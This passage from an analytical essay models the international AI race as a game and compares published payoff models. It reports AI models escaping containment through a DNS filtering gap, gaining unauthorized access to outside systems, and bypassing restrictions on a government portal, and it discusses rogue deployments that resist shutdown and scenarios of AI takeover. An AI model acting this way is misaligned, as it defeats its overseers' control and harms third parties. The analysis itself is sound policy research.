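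This model helps explain the strongest argument for a low q1. A state whose rival has dropped out has no one close behind it, so it can stop near the lines without losing its lead. Taken further, the argument implies that such a state would give up racing altogether, because it is already first.

That may be too hopeful. A rival that pauses this year can start again next year or carry on in secret, so the leader may feel pressure to race even when no rival is racing. Companies in the same country also compete with each other. OpenAI and Anthropic are both American, and they would keep competing if China paused, unless the US government stopped them. A leader that sincerely wants to be careful can also misjudge where the two lines are.

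Developing AI quickly does damage even without a competitor. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that if racing doubles the pace of development, safety researchers have only half as long to work with each generation of AI before a more capable one replaces it.

Several of these safeguards were in place during an incident at OpenAI in September 2026, and two of them failed. On September 20, an internal research model was working on a research question in a training environment with restricted internet access. It found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the internet's system for looking up addresses, and used it to contact an outside chatbot. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued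 for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1. It had already slowed down once that summer. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gave two reasons for that slowdown: a security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, and early evidence that an upcoming model might reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for hacking ability. By November, frontier training ran without live internet access, and a central system could cut off a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*.

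Both sides can cite this episode. Containment and the automatic shutdown behind it both failed inside one company, with no rival state involved. But the alarm worked, a person could still switch the model off, and OpenAI then interrupted some of its most valuable work for a week and a half in a fiercely competitive industry. The incident shows how control can fail inside one project, but not that such a failure would lead to a global catastrophe, since this model was trying to get the answer to a research question and reached only a chatbot.

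An AI system's unauthorized actions can go unnoticed for months. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during hacking tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic first searched roughly 141,000 transcripts and found three of the cases. It didn't find the fourth, which dated from January 2026, until August, because the first search had missed a set of transcripts. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. A seven-month delay does limited harm if the system stops when the test ends, but it might be far too long if the system could copy itself elsewhere and keep running.

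### Across the border and out of reach

Many AI accidents will do only local damage, like the failure of one country's power grid. If most failures were like this, a restrained state would be largely safe from its rival's accidents.

A system connected to the internet is harder to confine to one country. TechSpot reports that an OpenAI agent bypassed restrictions on an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics in June 2026, and that the authorities did not hear about it until September. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent reached individual patients' records. The harm was slight, but it affected a government that had no part in building the agent.

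Harm from the kind of system Katzke and Futerman have in mind would almost certainly cross borders, because its maker wanted it for its power over other states. The rival is therefore exposed from the start, and Katzke and Futerman add that the maker is exposed too.

Optimists about defense dispute the final step. They argue that by the time any AI could seize control, the world will contain many others that are nearly as capable, and defenders can use these to patch weaknesses and track down an escaped system. If progress is gradual, the escaped system will never be far ahead of the AIs used to find it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think governments could also use sabotage or a missile strike to stop the work in a particular data center almost instantly.

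How well a restrained state can defend itself depends on what it gave up. If it stopped frontier development years ago, its defenders will be using old systems against a new one. But a state can also show restraint by slowing down only a little and putting the effort into defense, in which case the gap may be manageable. AI defenders also have to be trustworthy, which is uncertain if their developers trained them in much the same way as the system they are fighting. Missiles can stop that system only if it has not spread beyond the building that houses it.

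Poor security makes this step worse. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum write that AI companies are generally thought to be at level two or three on a five-level security scale, where level five would keep out the best-resourced states. They cite this as a reason to doubt that a leader can stay far ahead, since rivals can steal its models. Theft also creates a second copy of the model, running where its maker can't switch it off.

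METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examines an early form of this problem. It assesses whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, and keep it going against attempts to shut it down. The four companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how they monitored them. METR concluded that the agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments but couldn't make them highly robust, so people could probably still have stopped such a system in early 2026. METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months.

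The companies had some influence over what METR published. Any of them could have left the exercise without the public knowing, and each could redact its own non-public information. METR stands by its conclusions but admits that it left out some unflattering claims that it couldn't solidly defend and that had little bearing on its main assessment.

### Disasters that take more than one actor

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list five ways AI could kill at least 100 million people or do comparable harm, only one of which is a misaligned system seizing control. The last column of this table covers what each would need besides one racing state.

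| Risk | How it happens | What it needs besides one racing state |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover by misaligned AGI | A system with the wrong goals seeks power and disempowers humanity | Nothing |
| Misuse of aligned AGI | Whoever controls the system uses it to dominate the world | Someone who wants to |
| Preventive war | A state attacks to keep its adversary from getting AGI | A state willing to attack |
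| Accumulating disruption | Successive shocks weaken society until it collapses | Many fragile institutions |
| Gradual takeover by aligned AI | People hand over power bit by bit because competition rewards it | Many competing organizations |

Only the first is a catastrophe in the sense used here. A single project can also cause the second, but in that case the system does what its controllers want.

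The gradual takeover is the clearest case of a disaster that no project could cause alone. If one company did better by letting AI make its investment decisions, its competitors would copy it, and governments and armies would hand decisions to AI for similar reasons. Each system would obey its owner, but after enough of these sensible choices, people might no longer be able to take the power back. One reckless laboratory could speed this up, but it couldn't make everyone else hand over their decisions.

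A catastrophe could require several actors without requiring two racing states, because the companies that hand over their decisions could all be in one country. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum write that most of the five risks are already present when only the adversary is racing, so a state can't make itself safe from them just by staying out of the race.

The five risks also rest on different assumptions, so a good argument against one may not weaken the case for the others, and may even strengthen it. If AI systems turn out to be reliably obedient, for example, a takeover by misaligned AI becomes less likely, but would-be dictators would have the obedient systems they need.

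### How likely experts think it is

The case that current models are safe depends heavily on the first of the five steps. Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low" in August, according to ai.rud.is. Two months later, METR published an outside opinion by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the company was right about the risk of catastrophe as of July. But they attributed the models' safety mostly to limited capabilities, and much less to alignment training or safeguards.

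Jurkovic and colleagues called Anthropic's case "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. After seeing examples that Anthropic had kept out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Their review was fairly light and relied entirely on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, though it made no redactions and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. If they are right, today's safety depends on limits that every frontier developer is working to remove, so it will not last by itself.

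The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, reached a similar view in February. It concluded that current systems lacked the capabilities for a loss of control but were improving in relevant ways, such as working autonomously. It also found that experts disagree widely about how likely a loss of control is.

Surveys show that researchers disagree widely about the risk and that the estimates are unstable. In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Among those asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, the median answer was 5 percent. Other respondents were asked about the same outcome happening because humans couldn't control advanced AI, and their median was 10 percent.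 The narrower event can't be more likely than the broader one that includes it, so the wording of the question, or chance differences in who answered it, must explain some of the difference.

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Carlsmith estimated the probability of each of six premises, assuming the earlier ones were true. His estimates were 65, 80, 40, 65, 40 and 95 percent, which multiply to about a 5 percent chance of an existential catastrophe by 2070. He later raised his overall estimate to more than 10 percent.

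Yudkowsky calls a common mistake in such calculations the "multiple-stage fallacy". People give every step a moderate probability without imagining that the earlier steps have happened, and they overlook other routes to the same outcome, so the final probability comes out too low. It can also come out too high, because a vivid story can make each step seem more likely than it is.

A calculation for a single system also leaves out the risk from later ones. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that even if the first AGI is safe, a later, more powerful one may not be. A state that races alone for long enough takes this risk many times. If each new generation carried an independent 2 percent chance of catastrophe, the chance over ten generations would be 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18 percent.

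None of these figures is an estimate of q1. Neither Grace and colleagues nor Carlsmith asked what would happen if one state raced while its rival held back. Their numbers cover all possible futures, including many in which several states and companies compete, so they can't show how much of the danger would remain if one side held back. Cotra calls the science of loss-of-control risk "nascent" and writes that it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk even over a few months.

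## What the danger from a lone racer does to the payoff ordering

Nobody has a reliable estimate of q1, the chance of catastrophe when exactly one state races. But we can work out which game two states would be playing at any given q1 if we also specify q2, the chance of catastrophe when both race, and how much a state would mind losing.

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a study for the research organization RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) assume that both countries suffer the full catastrophic loss even if only one accelerates. They list as a limitation that the game would change if a second accelerating country made catastrophe more likely. The calculation below, which is not from their study, lets the danger added by a second racer vary, so their assumption becomes one case among several.

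### From five outcomes to four payoffs

The contest can leave a state in five situations, each with its own value:

- W: the state wins the race and there is no catastrophe.
- N: both states restrain themselves.
- M: both race and there is no catastrophe.
- L: the rival races alone and wins, and there is no catastrophe. (In the airline model, L was the size of a loss. Here it is what life is worth to the loser.)
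- D: catastrophe.

We assume that W > N > M > L, and that D is no higher than L. As before, there is no catastrophe if neither state races. Both states are equally careful and value the outcomes in the same way. Each payoff is then an average of the good and bad results, weighted by their probabilities:

- Racing alone: T = (1 − q1)W + q1D
- Mutual restraint: R = N
- Restraining alone: S = (1 − q1)L + q1D
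- Mutual racing: P = (1 − q2)M + q2D

The term q1D appears in both T and S because a loss of control ruins both states, whichever of them built the system. In the story of the two drivers, q1 is zero, so T equals W and S equals L.

If q2 is at least as high as q1 and catastrophe isn't certain, T and R are both higher than S and P. Only the order within each pair can still vary, which leaves four possible games, namely Chicken, the prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt and harmony. Cobben and colleagues count 12 symmetric games for two players with two choices each, so these assumptions rule out the other eight, including Deadlock.

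### When to race and when to yield

Against a restrained rival, a state is tempted to race if T > R. Subtracting D from both sides gives

(1 − q1)(W − D) > N − D.

Solving for q1 turns this into a ceiling on the risk:

q1 < (W − N) / (W − D).

The numerator is the payoff from victory minus the payoff from mutual restraint. The denominator is the payoff from victory minus the payoff from ruin, so the ceiling falls as ruin gets worse.

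Against a rival that races, a state does better to restrain itself if S > P, which means

(L − D) / (M − D) > (1 − q2) / (1 − q1).

The left side is the value of losing divided by the value of surviving a contested race, with both measured relative to catastrophe. The right side is the share of the world's survival chance that would remain if the state joined the race. Suppose the world has a 70 percent chance of surviving one racer and a 49 percent chance of surviving two. Joining then preserves 0.49/0.70, or 70 percent, of that survival chance, so the state should hold back if losing is worth more than 70 percent as much as surviving a contested race.

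The same comparison, written as a subtraction, isolates the added risk:

S − P = (q2 − q1)(M − D) − (1 − q1)(M − L).

The first product is the danger that a state removes by holding back, multiplied by how much worse off a catastrophe would leave it. The second is M − L, the payoff the state gives up by losing the race, multiplied by the probability that the world survives its rival's racing. Yielding makes sense when the first product is larger. If q1 is as high as q2, the first product is zero, so Chicken depends on how much danger the second racer adds rather than on the total danger of racing.

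### Six worked cases

Let W = 10, N = 6, M = 5, L = 4 and D = 0. The values for victory (W) and catastrophe (D) only set the scale, so only the other three reflect assumptions about the state's preferences. Setting N at 6, for example, means that the state is indifferent between mutual restraint and a gamble with a 60 percent chance of victory and a 40 percent chance of catastrophe. This makes the state extremely reckless, but it keeps the arithmetic easy.

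| Pattern | q1 | q2 | T | R | S | P | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision only | 0% | 50% | 10 | 6 | 4 | 2.5 | Chicken |
| Winner only | 30% | 30% | 7 | 6 | 2.8 | 3.5 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Winner only | 50% | 50% | 5 | 6 | 2 | 2.5 | Stag hunt |
| Independent chances | 10% | 19% | 9 | 6 | 3.6 | 4.05 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Independent chances | 30% | 51% | 7 | 6 | 2.8 | 2.45 | Chicken |
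| Independent chances | 50% | 75% | 5 | 6 | 2 | 1.25 | Harmony |

When q1 is 30 percent, T, R and S are the same whether only the winner's system or either system could cause the catastrophe. But P is 3.5 if only the winner's system could cause it, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma, and 2.45 if either could, which makes it Chicken. When q2 is 50 percent, the game is Chicken if the danger comes entirely from the collision and a stag hunt if it comes entirely from the winner. Two analysts could therefore agree that a two-state race has a 50 percent chance of ending in catastrophe and still give a government opposite advice about what to do if its rival races.

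The table's risk levels are high, but some published models use higher ones. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) uses a 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed as its baseline and 25 percent as a cautious lower value. It models three laboratories, so neither figure translates directly into q1 or q2. If we treat 75 percent as q2 anyway, the game is Chicken under the collision pattern, a stag hunt under the winner-only pattern and harmony under independent chances. At 25 percent, the collision pattern still gives Chicken, and the other two give a prisoner's dilemma.

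### A danger that lowers two payoffs

In the drivers' story, danger affects only one of the four payoffs, P. Lone-racer risk lowers both T, the payoff for racing alone, and S, the payoff for restraining alone, so racing alone is less tempting but restraining alone also gives less protection. With the values in the table, each ten-percentage-point increase in q1 lowers T by 1 point and S by 0.4.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum present the case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma with T = 4, R = 3, P = 2 and S = 0. To account for the risks of racing, they reduce P from 2 to 1. They later reduce T from 4 to 3 because the first state to build AGI might not gain lasting dominance over the others. They leave S at 0 throughout, even though they think most of the risks are already present when only the rival races. On that view, the risks should lower T and S as well as P.

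Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn against reading much into the numbers beyond their order, and they mention in a footnote that human extinction may be substantially worse than a rival's dominance. If it is, P could fall below S and a state would do better to yield, unless the lone racer's risk also lowers S. The tables don't give separate figures for one racer and two, so they can't show which payoff is lower. Perhaps for this reason, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on whether a state should race against an opponent that is certain to race. They argue that no opponent is certain to race, and that a state's restraint makes its opponent less likely to do so.

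### When the second racer adds nothing

If only the winner's system matters and both states are equally careful, then q1 = q2 and the added risk is zero. Calling the common risk q, the comparison between racing and yielding reduces to

P − S = (1 − q)(M − L).

D has dropped out of the comparison, so a state does better to race against a racer as long as surviving a contested race is better than losing, however terrible the catastrophe would be. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, calls this the "cancellation effect". Tan compares the payoffs from deploying AGI first and coming second. The expected harm from ruin appears in both, so it doesn't affect the choice between them.

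The size of the catastrophe still affects the other comparison, between racing alone and mutual restraint. With the table's values, T falls below R once q passes 40 percent. Below that, the winner-only pattern gives a prisoner's dilemma, and above it a stag hunt. A greater danger can therefore give each state a reason to stop if the other also stops, but not a reason to stop alone. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms exposed to a danger that depends on the leader's capabilities. In their model too, a higher risk makes mutual restraint possible, while a low risk leaves only racing.

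All of this assumes that M is higher than L, and M is the hardest of the five values to estimate. If a contested race gave each state an even chance of winning, M would be halfway between W and L, at 7. Setting it at 5 assumes that the rivalry itself lowers the payoff by 2 points, through expense, tension or a divided victory.

If the rivalry reduces payoffs by much more than that, M may fall below L. With M at 3 and both risks at 30 percent, the payoffs are 7, 6, 2.8 and 2.1. This ordering makes the game Chicken even though the second racer adds no danger. The crash in this version is an exhausting contest rather than a loss of control, and a state avoids it by letting its rival win.

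If the rivalry itself doesn't reduce the states' payoffs, M is 7 and exceeds N. The two states then prefer mutual racing to mutual restraint as long as q2 is below about 14 percent, an ordering called Deadlock. Researchers sometimes build this ordering into their games. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a game in which two players who both cut corners in a round earn more than two who are both careful. Over the whole race, mutual care is the better policy only if the accumulated risk of disaster can exceed about 13 percent.

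### How much added danger is enough

Chicken survives lone-racer risk if the second racer adds enough danger to outweigh the price of losing. "Enough" has an exact meaning here. Joining the race must destroy more than a fraction

(M − L) / (M − D)

of whatever survival chance the lone racer has left. With the table's values, that fraction is one fifth. If a lone racer poses no danger, q2 has to exceed 20 percent. If q1 is 10 percent, the world has a 90 percent chance of surviving, a fifth of that is 18 points, and q2 has to exceed 28 percent. If q1 is 30 percent, q2 has to exceed 44 percent.

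The assumption that a catastrophe requires both rivals to race therefore produces a game of Chicken only if the danger when both race is high enough. With q1 at zero and q2 at 10 percent, P is 4.5 and S is 4, so a state would rather risk a catastrophe than lose the race.

Rivalry pressure makes Chicken more likely, because the more care the racers lose when both race, the stronger the case for either one to leave the race. In the earlier example of this pressure, the risk of catastrophe is 10 percent if one side races (q1) and 36 percent if both do (q2). The payoffs are 9 for racing alone, 6 for mutual restraint, 3.6 for holding back while the rival races, and 3.2 for racing against a racer. The game is Chicken because holding back against a racer pays more than racing too. With the same q1 and no loss of care, q2 would be 19 percent and the game would be a prisoner's dilemma.

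In this kind of Chicken, a state facing a racer does better to yield, as a driver does on Russell's road, but yielding doesn't guarantee its survival as it does the driver's. If the chances of catastrophe are independent and q1 is 30 percent, the state's payoff is 2.8 if it holds back and 2.45 if it races too. Even if it holds back, it has a 30 percent chance of ruin and gets less than half of what mutual restraint would give it.

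The two states may also fail to settle who yields. In the equilibrium where both randomize, each races 74 percent of the time, according to the earlier formula. They both race at once 55 percent of the time, and the overall chance of catastrophe is about 40 percent, higher than if one state had conceded.

A state that trusts its own engineers more than its rival's has another reason not to yield. Its T depends on the chance that its own project fails, while its S depends on the chance that the rival's does. In the earlier example of a careful state, the risk is 22 percent if it races alone, 50 percent if its rival does and 36 percent if both do. Its payoffs are then T = 7.8, R = 6, S = 2 and P = 3.2. If the rival is already racing, joining lowers the risk. Racing gives the state a higher payoff whether the rival holds back (T > R) or races (P > S).

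Tan calls the extra incentive a "saviour premium" and points out that it grows with the harm ruin would cause, so those who fear catastrophe most may race hardest. Each state can believe it is the more careful one, in which case at least one is wrong.

### From the prisoner's dilemma to harmony

When the two projects fail independently, the survival chance with two racers is the square of the chance with one. The ratio (1 − q2)/(1 − q1) is then simply 1 − q1, and both comparisons become thresholds for the same number. Yielding to a racer makes sense if

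q1 > (M − L) / (M − D),

and racing alone is tempting if

q1 < (W − N) / (W − D).

With the table's values, these thresholds are 20 and 40 percent. Below 20 percent, a state would rather accept the added danger than lose, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Between 20 and 40 percent, winning is worth the risk of racing alone but not the risk of both states racing, so the game is Chicken. Above 40 percent, a state wouldn't race even if its rival didn't, so the game is harmony.

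Chicken occupies a middle range here, and that range exists only if the threshold for yielding is lower than the ceiling on temptation. Rearranging gives the condition

(L − D)(W − D) > (N − D)(M − D).

The condition holds in the table, since 4 × 10 = 40 is greater than 6 × 5 = 30. If losing were worth only 2, the left side would fall to 20 and Chicken would disappear. The game would then be a prisoner's dilemma up to 40 percent, a stag hunt from 40 to 60 percent and harmony beyond that. So the game can be Chicken only if the prize is large enough to tempt a lone racer and defeat is mild enough to accept.

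*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* assumes that only the winner's system matters, and finds harmony only if doom is certain. A commenter on the post anticipates the last stage, noting that if a loser's misaligned system can also cause doom, harmony could cover the whole upper part of the range.

These thresholds are high because the state in the table is so reckless. Suppose a more cautious state has the same values except that D is −90 instead of 0. Ruin is then 24 times as far below mutual restraint as victory is above it. The threshold for yielding falls to about 1 percent and the ceiling on temptation to 4 percent. The order of the games doesn't change, but harmony now begins at a risk that many AI researchers would consider low.

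Under the winner-only pattern, the same cautious state faces a prisoner's dilemma below 4 percent and a stag hunt above it. It never faces Chicken, because joining a rival who is already racing adds no risk of catastrophe. Extreme fear of extinction would give a small added risk more weight, but it makes no difference when the added risk is zero.

A commenter on the LessWrong post observes that an individual decision-maker might see fast AI progress as the difference between dying of old age and living almost indefinitely. A leader who thinks this way may value W far above N, and so accept a chance of catastrophe that would appall the people they govern.

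### When defeat is as bad as extinction

Some people rank a rival's victory as low as extinction, which means L = D. The payoff for restraining alone, S, is then D whatever q1 is, because the state considers both outcomes equally bad. The payoff for mutual racing, P, is higher than D as long as there is any chance of survival. With q2 at 99 percent and M at 5, P is 0.05 and S is 0, so the state would still rather race.

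A state with these values never prefers to yield, so it can't be in a game of Chicken or harmony. It faces a prisoner's dilemma if q1 is low enough to make racing alone tempting, and a stag hunt otherwise. If its rival races, the state will race too, whatever the evidence about the added danger of a second racer, unless that evidence proves that joining would make catastrophe certain.

Formal models often include a parameter for how bad it is for a team when a rival wins. In the model from *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), teams compete to build the first powerful AI and may skimp on safety to win. Its parameter, enmity, runs from 0 to 1. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) explains that a disaster is worth zero to every team. An enmity of 1 therefore makes a rival's victory as bad as a disaster. If the winner gets 10 and a loser gets 4, the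 loser's enmity is 0.6. Armstrong and colleagues find that more enmity can make a disaster more likely.

Tan comes close to L = D in words, writing of "the certain doom of the follower", but the equations don't go that far. In the winner-takes-all case, a follower gets nothing if its rival succeeds and suffers the full harm of the catastrophe if its rival loses control, so coming second is still better than catastrophe. Katzke and Futerman's model does rank the two equally.

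The ranking is easier to believe of rulers than of a whole population. For a ruling party or a head of government, losing all power to a foreign enemy may well feel like the end of everything. But governments have surrendered in war when the alternative was annihilation, and the survivors mostly preferred occupation to death. A commenter on the LessWrong post doubts that a winner would wipe out the losers, and expects most of the losers' values to survive if the two sides have much in common. Still, an AI-backed dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow would be worse than most historical occupations, so the gap between L and D might be smaller than precedent suggests.

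Fear of losing, however strong, has no bearing on whether to race against a rival that is truly holding back, because L doesn't appear in the condition for T > R. The LessWrong post makes this point in reply to Hunter Ash, who had argued that a state must race unless the chance of doom is well above 50 percent, because a rival might build the system in secret and win.

Ash's worry does count for something, because what L affects is how much trust restraint requires. Consider the winner-only case with both risks at 50 percent, which is a stag hunt. A state should restrain itself if the probability that its rival will do the same exceeds

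(P − S) / [(P − S) + (R − T)].

With L at 4, that is 0.5/1.5, or 33 percent. With L at 0, it is 2.5/3.5, or 71 percent. Mutual restraint is an equilibrium in both cases, but the state that sees defeat as extinction needs much stronger assurance before it will hold back.

The two rivals may also value defeat differently. Suppose each project has an independent 30 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, and one state puts L at 4 while the other puts it at 0. The first state, which minds defeat less, is playing Chicken, while the second is playing a prisoner's dilemma. In the only equilibrium, the second state races and the first yields.

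That gives each government a reason to exaggerate how unbearable defeat would be, much as a driver in Chicken gains by throwing away the steering wheel. If both governments believe their own exaggerations as well as each other's, they both race. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) find a related pattern in *Safety Not Guaranteed*. When the competitors in a race for a risky technology are only moderately adversarial, the one that is behind doesn't use the technology unless it catches up.

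### If the failure harms only the racer

The analysis so far assumes that a failure ruins both states. Suppose instead that it ruins only the state that built the failed project, as an accident confined to that state's power grid and armed forces might. The rival's accident then doesn't harm a state that holds back, so S = L. A racing state still faces the risk from its own project. If that risk is 30 percent, the table's values give T = 7, R = 6, S = 4 and P = 3.5, which is the payoff ordering of Chicken.

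If a failure again ruins both states, but only the winner's system can cause one, P is still 3.5, because a state in a contested race still faces a 30 percent chance of ruin. S falls to 2.8, because staying out no longer protects a state from its rival's failure. S is now lower than P, which changes the game from Chicken to a prisoner's dilemma.

Damage can also be partly shared. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, include this possibility in a model of competing developers. If an unsafe developer has a disaster, its safe competitor loses a fraction γ of its own payoff, from none of it (γ = 0) to all of it (γ = 1). In the notation used here, that makes the payoff for restraining alone

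S = (1 − γq1)L + γq1D.

Han and colleagues leave the payoff for two unsafe developers unchanged. With P at 3.5 and q1 at 30 percent, S stays above P as long as γ is less than about 0.42. A restrained state can suffer a fair amount of damage from its rival's accident and still do better by yielding than by racing. In their own model, more sharing of the damage makes unsafe behavior somewhat more common in long races and has little effect in short ones.

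The game can remain Chicken even when damage is shared. If the two projects fail independently and either failure ruins both states, S is still higher than P, at 2.8 against 2.45. Both payoffs are 30 percent lower than under purely private damage. The rival's project threatens the state whether or not the state joins the race, so it makes both options worse without changing which is better. The state's own project adds a separate danger, which the state can remove by holding back. In the winner-only pattern, by contrast, the state's project replaces the rival's as the source of danger whenever it wins, so holding back doesn't make anyone safer.

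A state that yields suffers much of its loss later, by living in a world its rival dominates, and it never suffers that part if the rival's system ruins everyone first. The airlines, by contrast, pay for screening whether or not somebody else's bomb destroys the plane.

Some of the losses from yielding do come immediately, such as lost revenue or a weaker army in the years before anyone wins. Suppose they lower the payoff from yielding, S, by 0.4. With private damage, S falls from 4 to 3.6, which is still above the 3.5 for mutual racing. With shared damage, S falls from 2.8 to 2.4, just below the 2.45 for mutual racing, so the state races. Sharing the damage can therefore make a state race when yielding brings immediate losses, even if the two projects fail independently.

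Tan proposes creating private damage deliberately by requiring a developer to post capital before deploying AGI and forfeit it for deploying without an independent safety certificate. Shared ruin cancels out of the comparison between first and second place, but this loss would not, because it would fall only on the deployer. To close the gap completely, the forfeited sum would have to equal twice the cost of the catastrophe, which Tan concedes is impossible in practice. Smaller sums would still make deployment less attractive if some authority could collect them from a state that believed it was about to win.

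## Where published models of the AI race put the danger

Anyone who draws up a payoff table for the AI race has to decide whether the risk of catastrophe lowers only P, the payoff for mutual racing, or also T and S, the payoffs when only one side races. Six published models differ on this. Some of the papers give reasons for their choice, but none tests it against evidence about AI systems.

| Model | Danger if one state races | Danger if both race | Games it can produce |
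|---|---|---|---|
| Abraham and colleagues | A fixed cost to both states | The same cost | Prisoner's dilemma, stag hunt |
| The LessWrong post | The chance that the winner's system is misaligned | The same chance | Prisoner's dilemma, stag hunt |
| *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* | 12.3% if the states are evenly matched | 15% | Prisoner's dilemma, stag hunt, harmony |
| The Chicken game from 2018 | The harm from one reckless project | The harm from two, added together | Chicken and several others |
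| Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum | Described in the text but missing from the tables | Lowers P | Stag hunt in the final table |
| Katzke and Futerman | Threatens the racer as well as its rival | Threatens both | Stag hunt in the text, harmony in the table |

### The same danger with one racer or two

In the model by Abraham and colleagues, each of two countries chooses between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace that gives up some safety. Exactly one of them builds AGI first. It receives A, and the other receives B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of finishing first. If only one accelerates, the slower country still finishes first with probability x, which is less than one half. Both countries pay a cost c if either one accelerates. The payoffs are:

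- T = (1 − x)A + xB − c
- R = (A + B)/2
- S = xA + (1 − x)B − c
- P = (A + B)/2 − c

The comparison that matters against a racer is

P − S = (0.5 − x)(A − B).

The cost cancels, as shared ruin does in Tan's model, so accelerating against a racer is always better. Against a restrained rival the comparison is

T − R = (0.5 − x)(A − B) − c,

which does contain the cost. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if c is smaller than (0.5 − x)(A − B) and a stag hunt, which Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game, if c is larger.

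Suppose A = 10, B = 4 and x = 0.25. Accelerating then raises a country's chance of finishing first by 25 percentage points, whatever its rival does. First place is worth 6 more than second place, so this increase is worth 1.5. The next table uses these values, but its cost depends on how many countries accelerate, which is not the case in the study. Only the first two rows follow the study's rule.

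| Cost if one accelerates | Cost if both do | T | R | S | P | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 7.5 | 7 | 4.5 | 6 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 2 | 2 | 6.5 | 7 | 3.5 | 5 | Stag hunt |
| 0 | 2 | 8.5 | 7 | 5.5 | 5 | Chicken |
| 1 | 3 | 7.5 | 7 | 4.5 | 4 | Chicken |
| 2 | 4 | 6.5 | 7 | 3.5 | 3 | Harmony |

Racing alone is tempting as long as one accelerating country causes a loss of less than 1.5. Yielding to a racer makes sense if a second accelerating country would add more than 1.5 to that loss. Mutual racing causes the same loss in the second and third rows, leaving each country with a payoff of 5. But a country facing a racer should race in the second row and yield in the third, because its restraint removes the loss only in the third.

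Abraham and colleagues let c stand for several disasters at once, including misuse, an uncontrolled AGI and instability between great powers. These disasters may belong in different cells, which a single cost can't represent.

In an appendix, Abraham and colleagues consider Chicken, defined loosely as any game in which each country prefers to do the opposite of the other. They say this would require the careful country to be more likely to win, along with either a higher payoff for second place than for first or a negative catastrophe cost. They call these conditions generally unrealistic.

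Their own payoff formulas impose an even stricter condition. Each country prefers the opposite of what its rival does only if (0.5 − x)(A − B) is negative and larger than c. So c must be negative, which means acceleration would have to benefit the world. Even then, the payoffs would not match the full Chicken ordering, because both countries would prefer mutual acceleration to mutual restraint.

The study also has a version with many rounds, in which AGI may not arrive for some time and the countries earn interim returns from ordinary AI progress. Here too, c cancels out when a country decides how to respond to a rival that races. But the interim returns don't cancel out, and they can turn the game into Chicken.

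The stag hunt in the second row can turn into Chicken if AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving in each round. In this example, the interim return is 1 for each country if both hold back and 0.2 for each if both accelerate. If only one accelerates, it gets 1.2 and the other gets 0.5. Weighting the AGI payoffs by 10 percent and the interim returns by 90 percent gives T = 1.73, R = 1.6, S = 0.8 and P = 0.68. These figures are an illustration and do not come from the study. The game is Chicken because the interim return is lowest when both countries accelerate, and a country that yields is no better protected from a catastrophe than before.

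The LessWrong post puts the danger in the same places but treats it as a probability, p, that the winner's system is misaligned. If neither state builds superintelligence, both get 0. If one builds it successfully, that state gets W and the other loses the same amount. If both build, each has an even chance of winning. A misaligned winner gives both states the doom payoff D, which is a large negative number. So

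- T = (1 − p)W + pD
- R = 0
- S = −(1 − p)W + pD
- P = pD

The difference P − S is (1 − p)W, which is positive unless doom is certain. T equals R at the crossover point

p = W / (W + |D|).

The game is a prisoner's dilemma below this value and a stag hunt above it. The crossover is at 10 percent if doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, and at 1 percent if doom is 99 times as bad.

With W = 1 and D = −9, a 5 percent chance of doom gives T = 0.5, R = 0, P = −0.45 and S = −1.4, which is a prisoner's dilemma. A 20 percent chance gives T = −1, R = 0, P = −1.8 and S = −2.6, which is a stag hunt. The higher risk removes the temptation to race alone, because T is now below R. It also lowers P and S, but S is never greater than P, whatever the risk.

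The post makes a good case that an agreement could hold at a fairly low risk of doom. But it assumes that only the winner's alignment matters, and on that assumption a state has no reason to stop if its rival continues.

### When the careful state might still win

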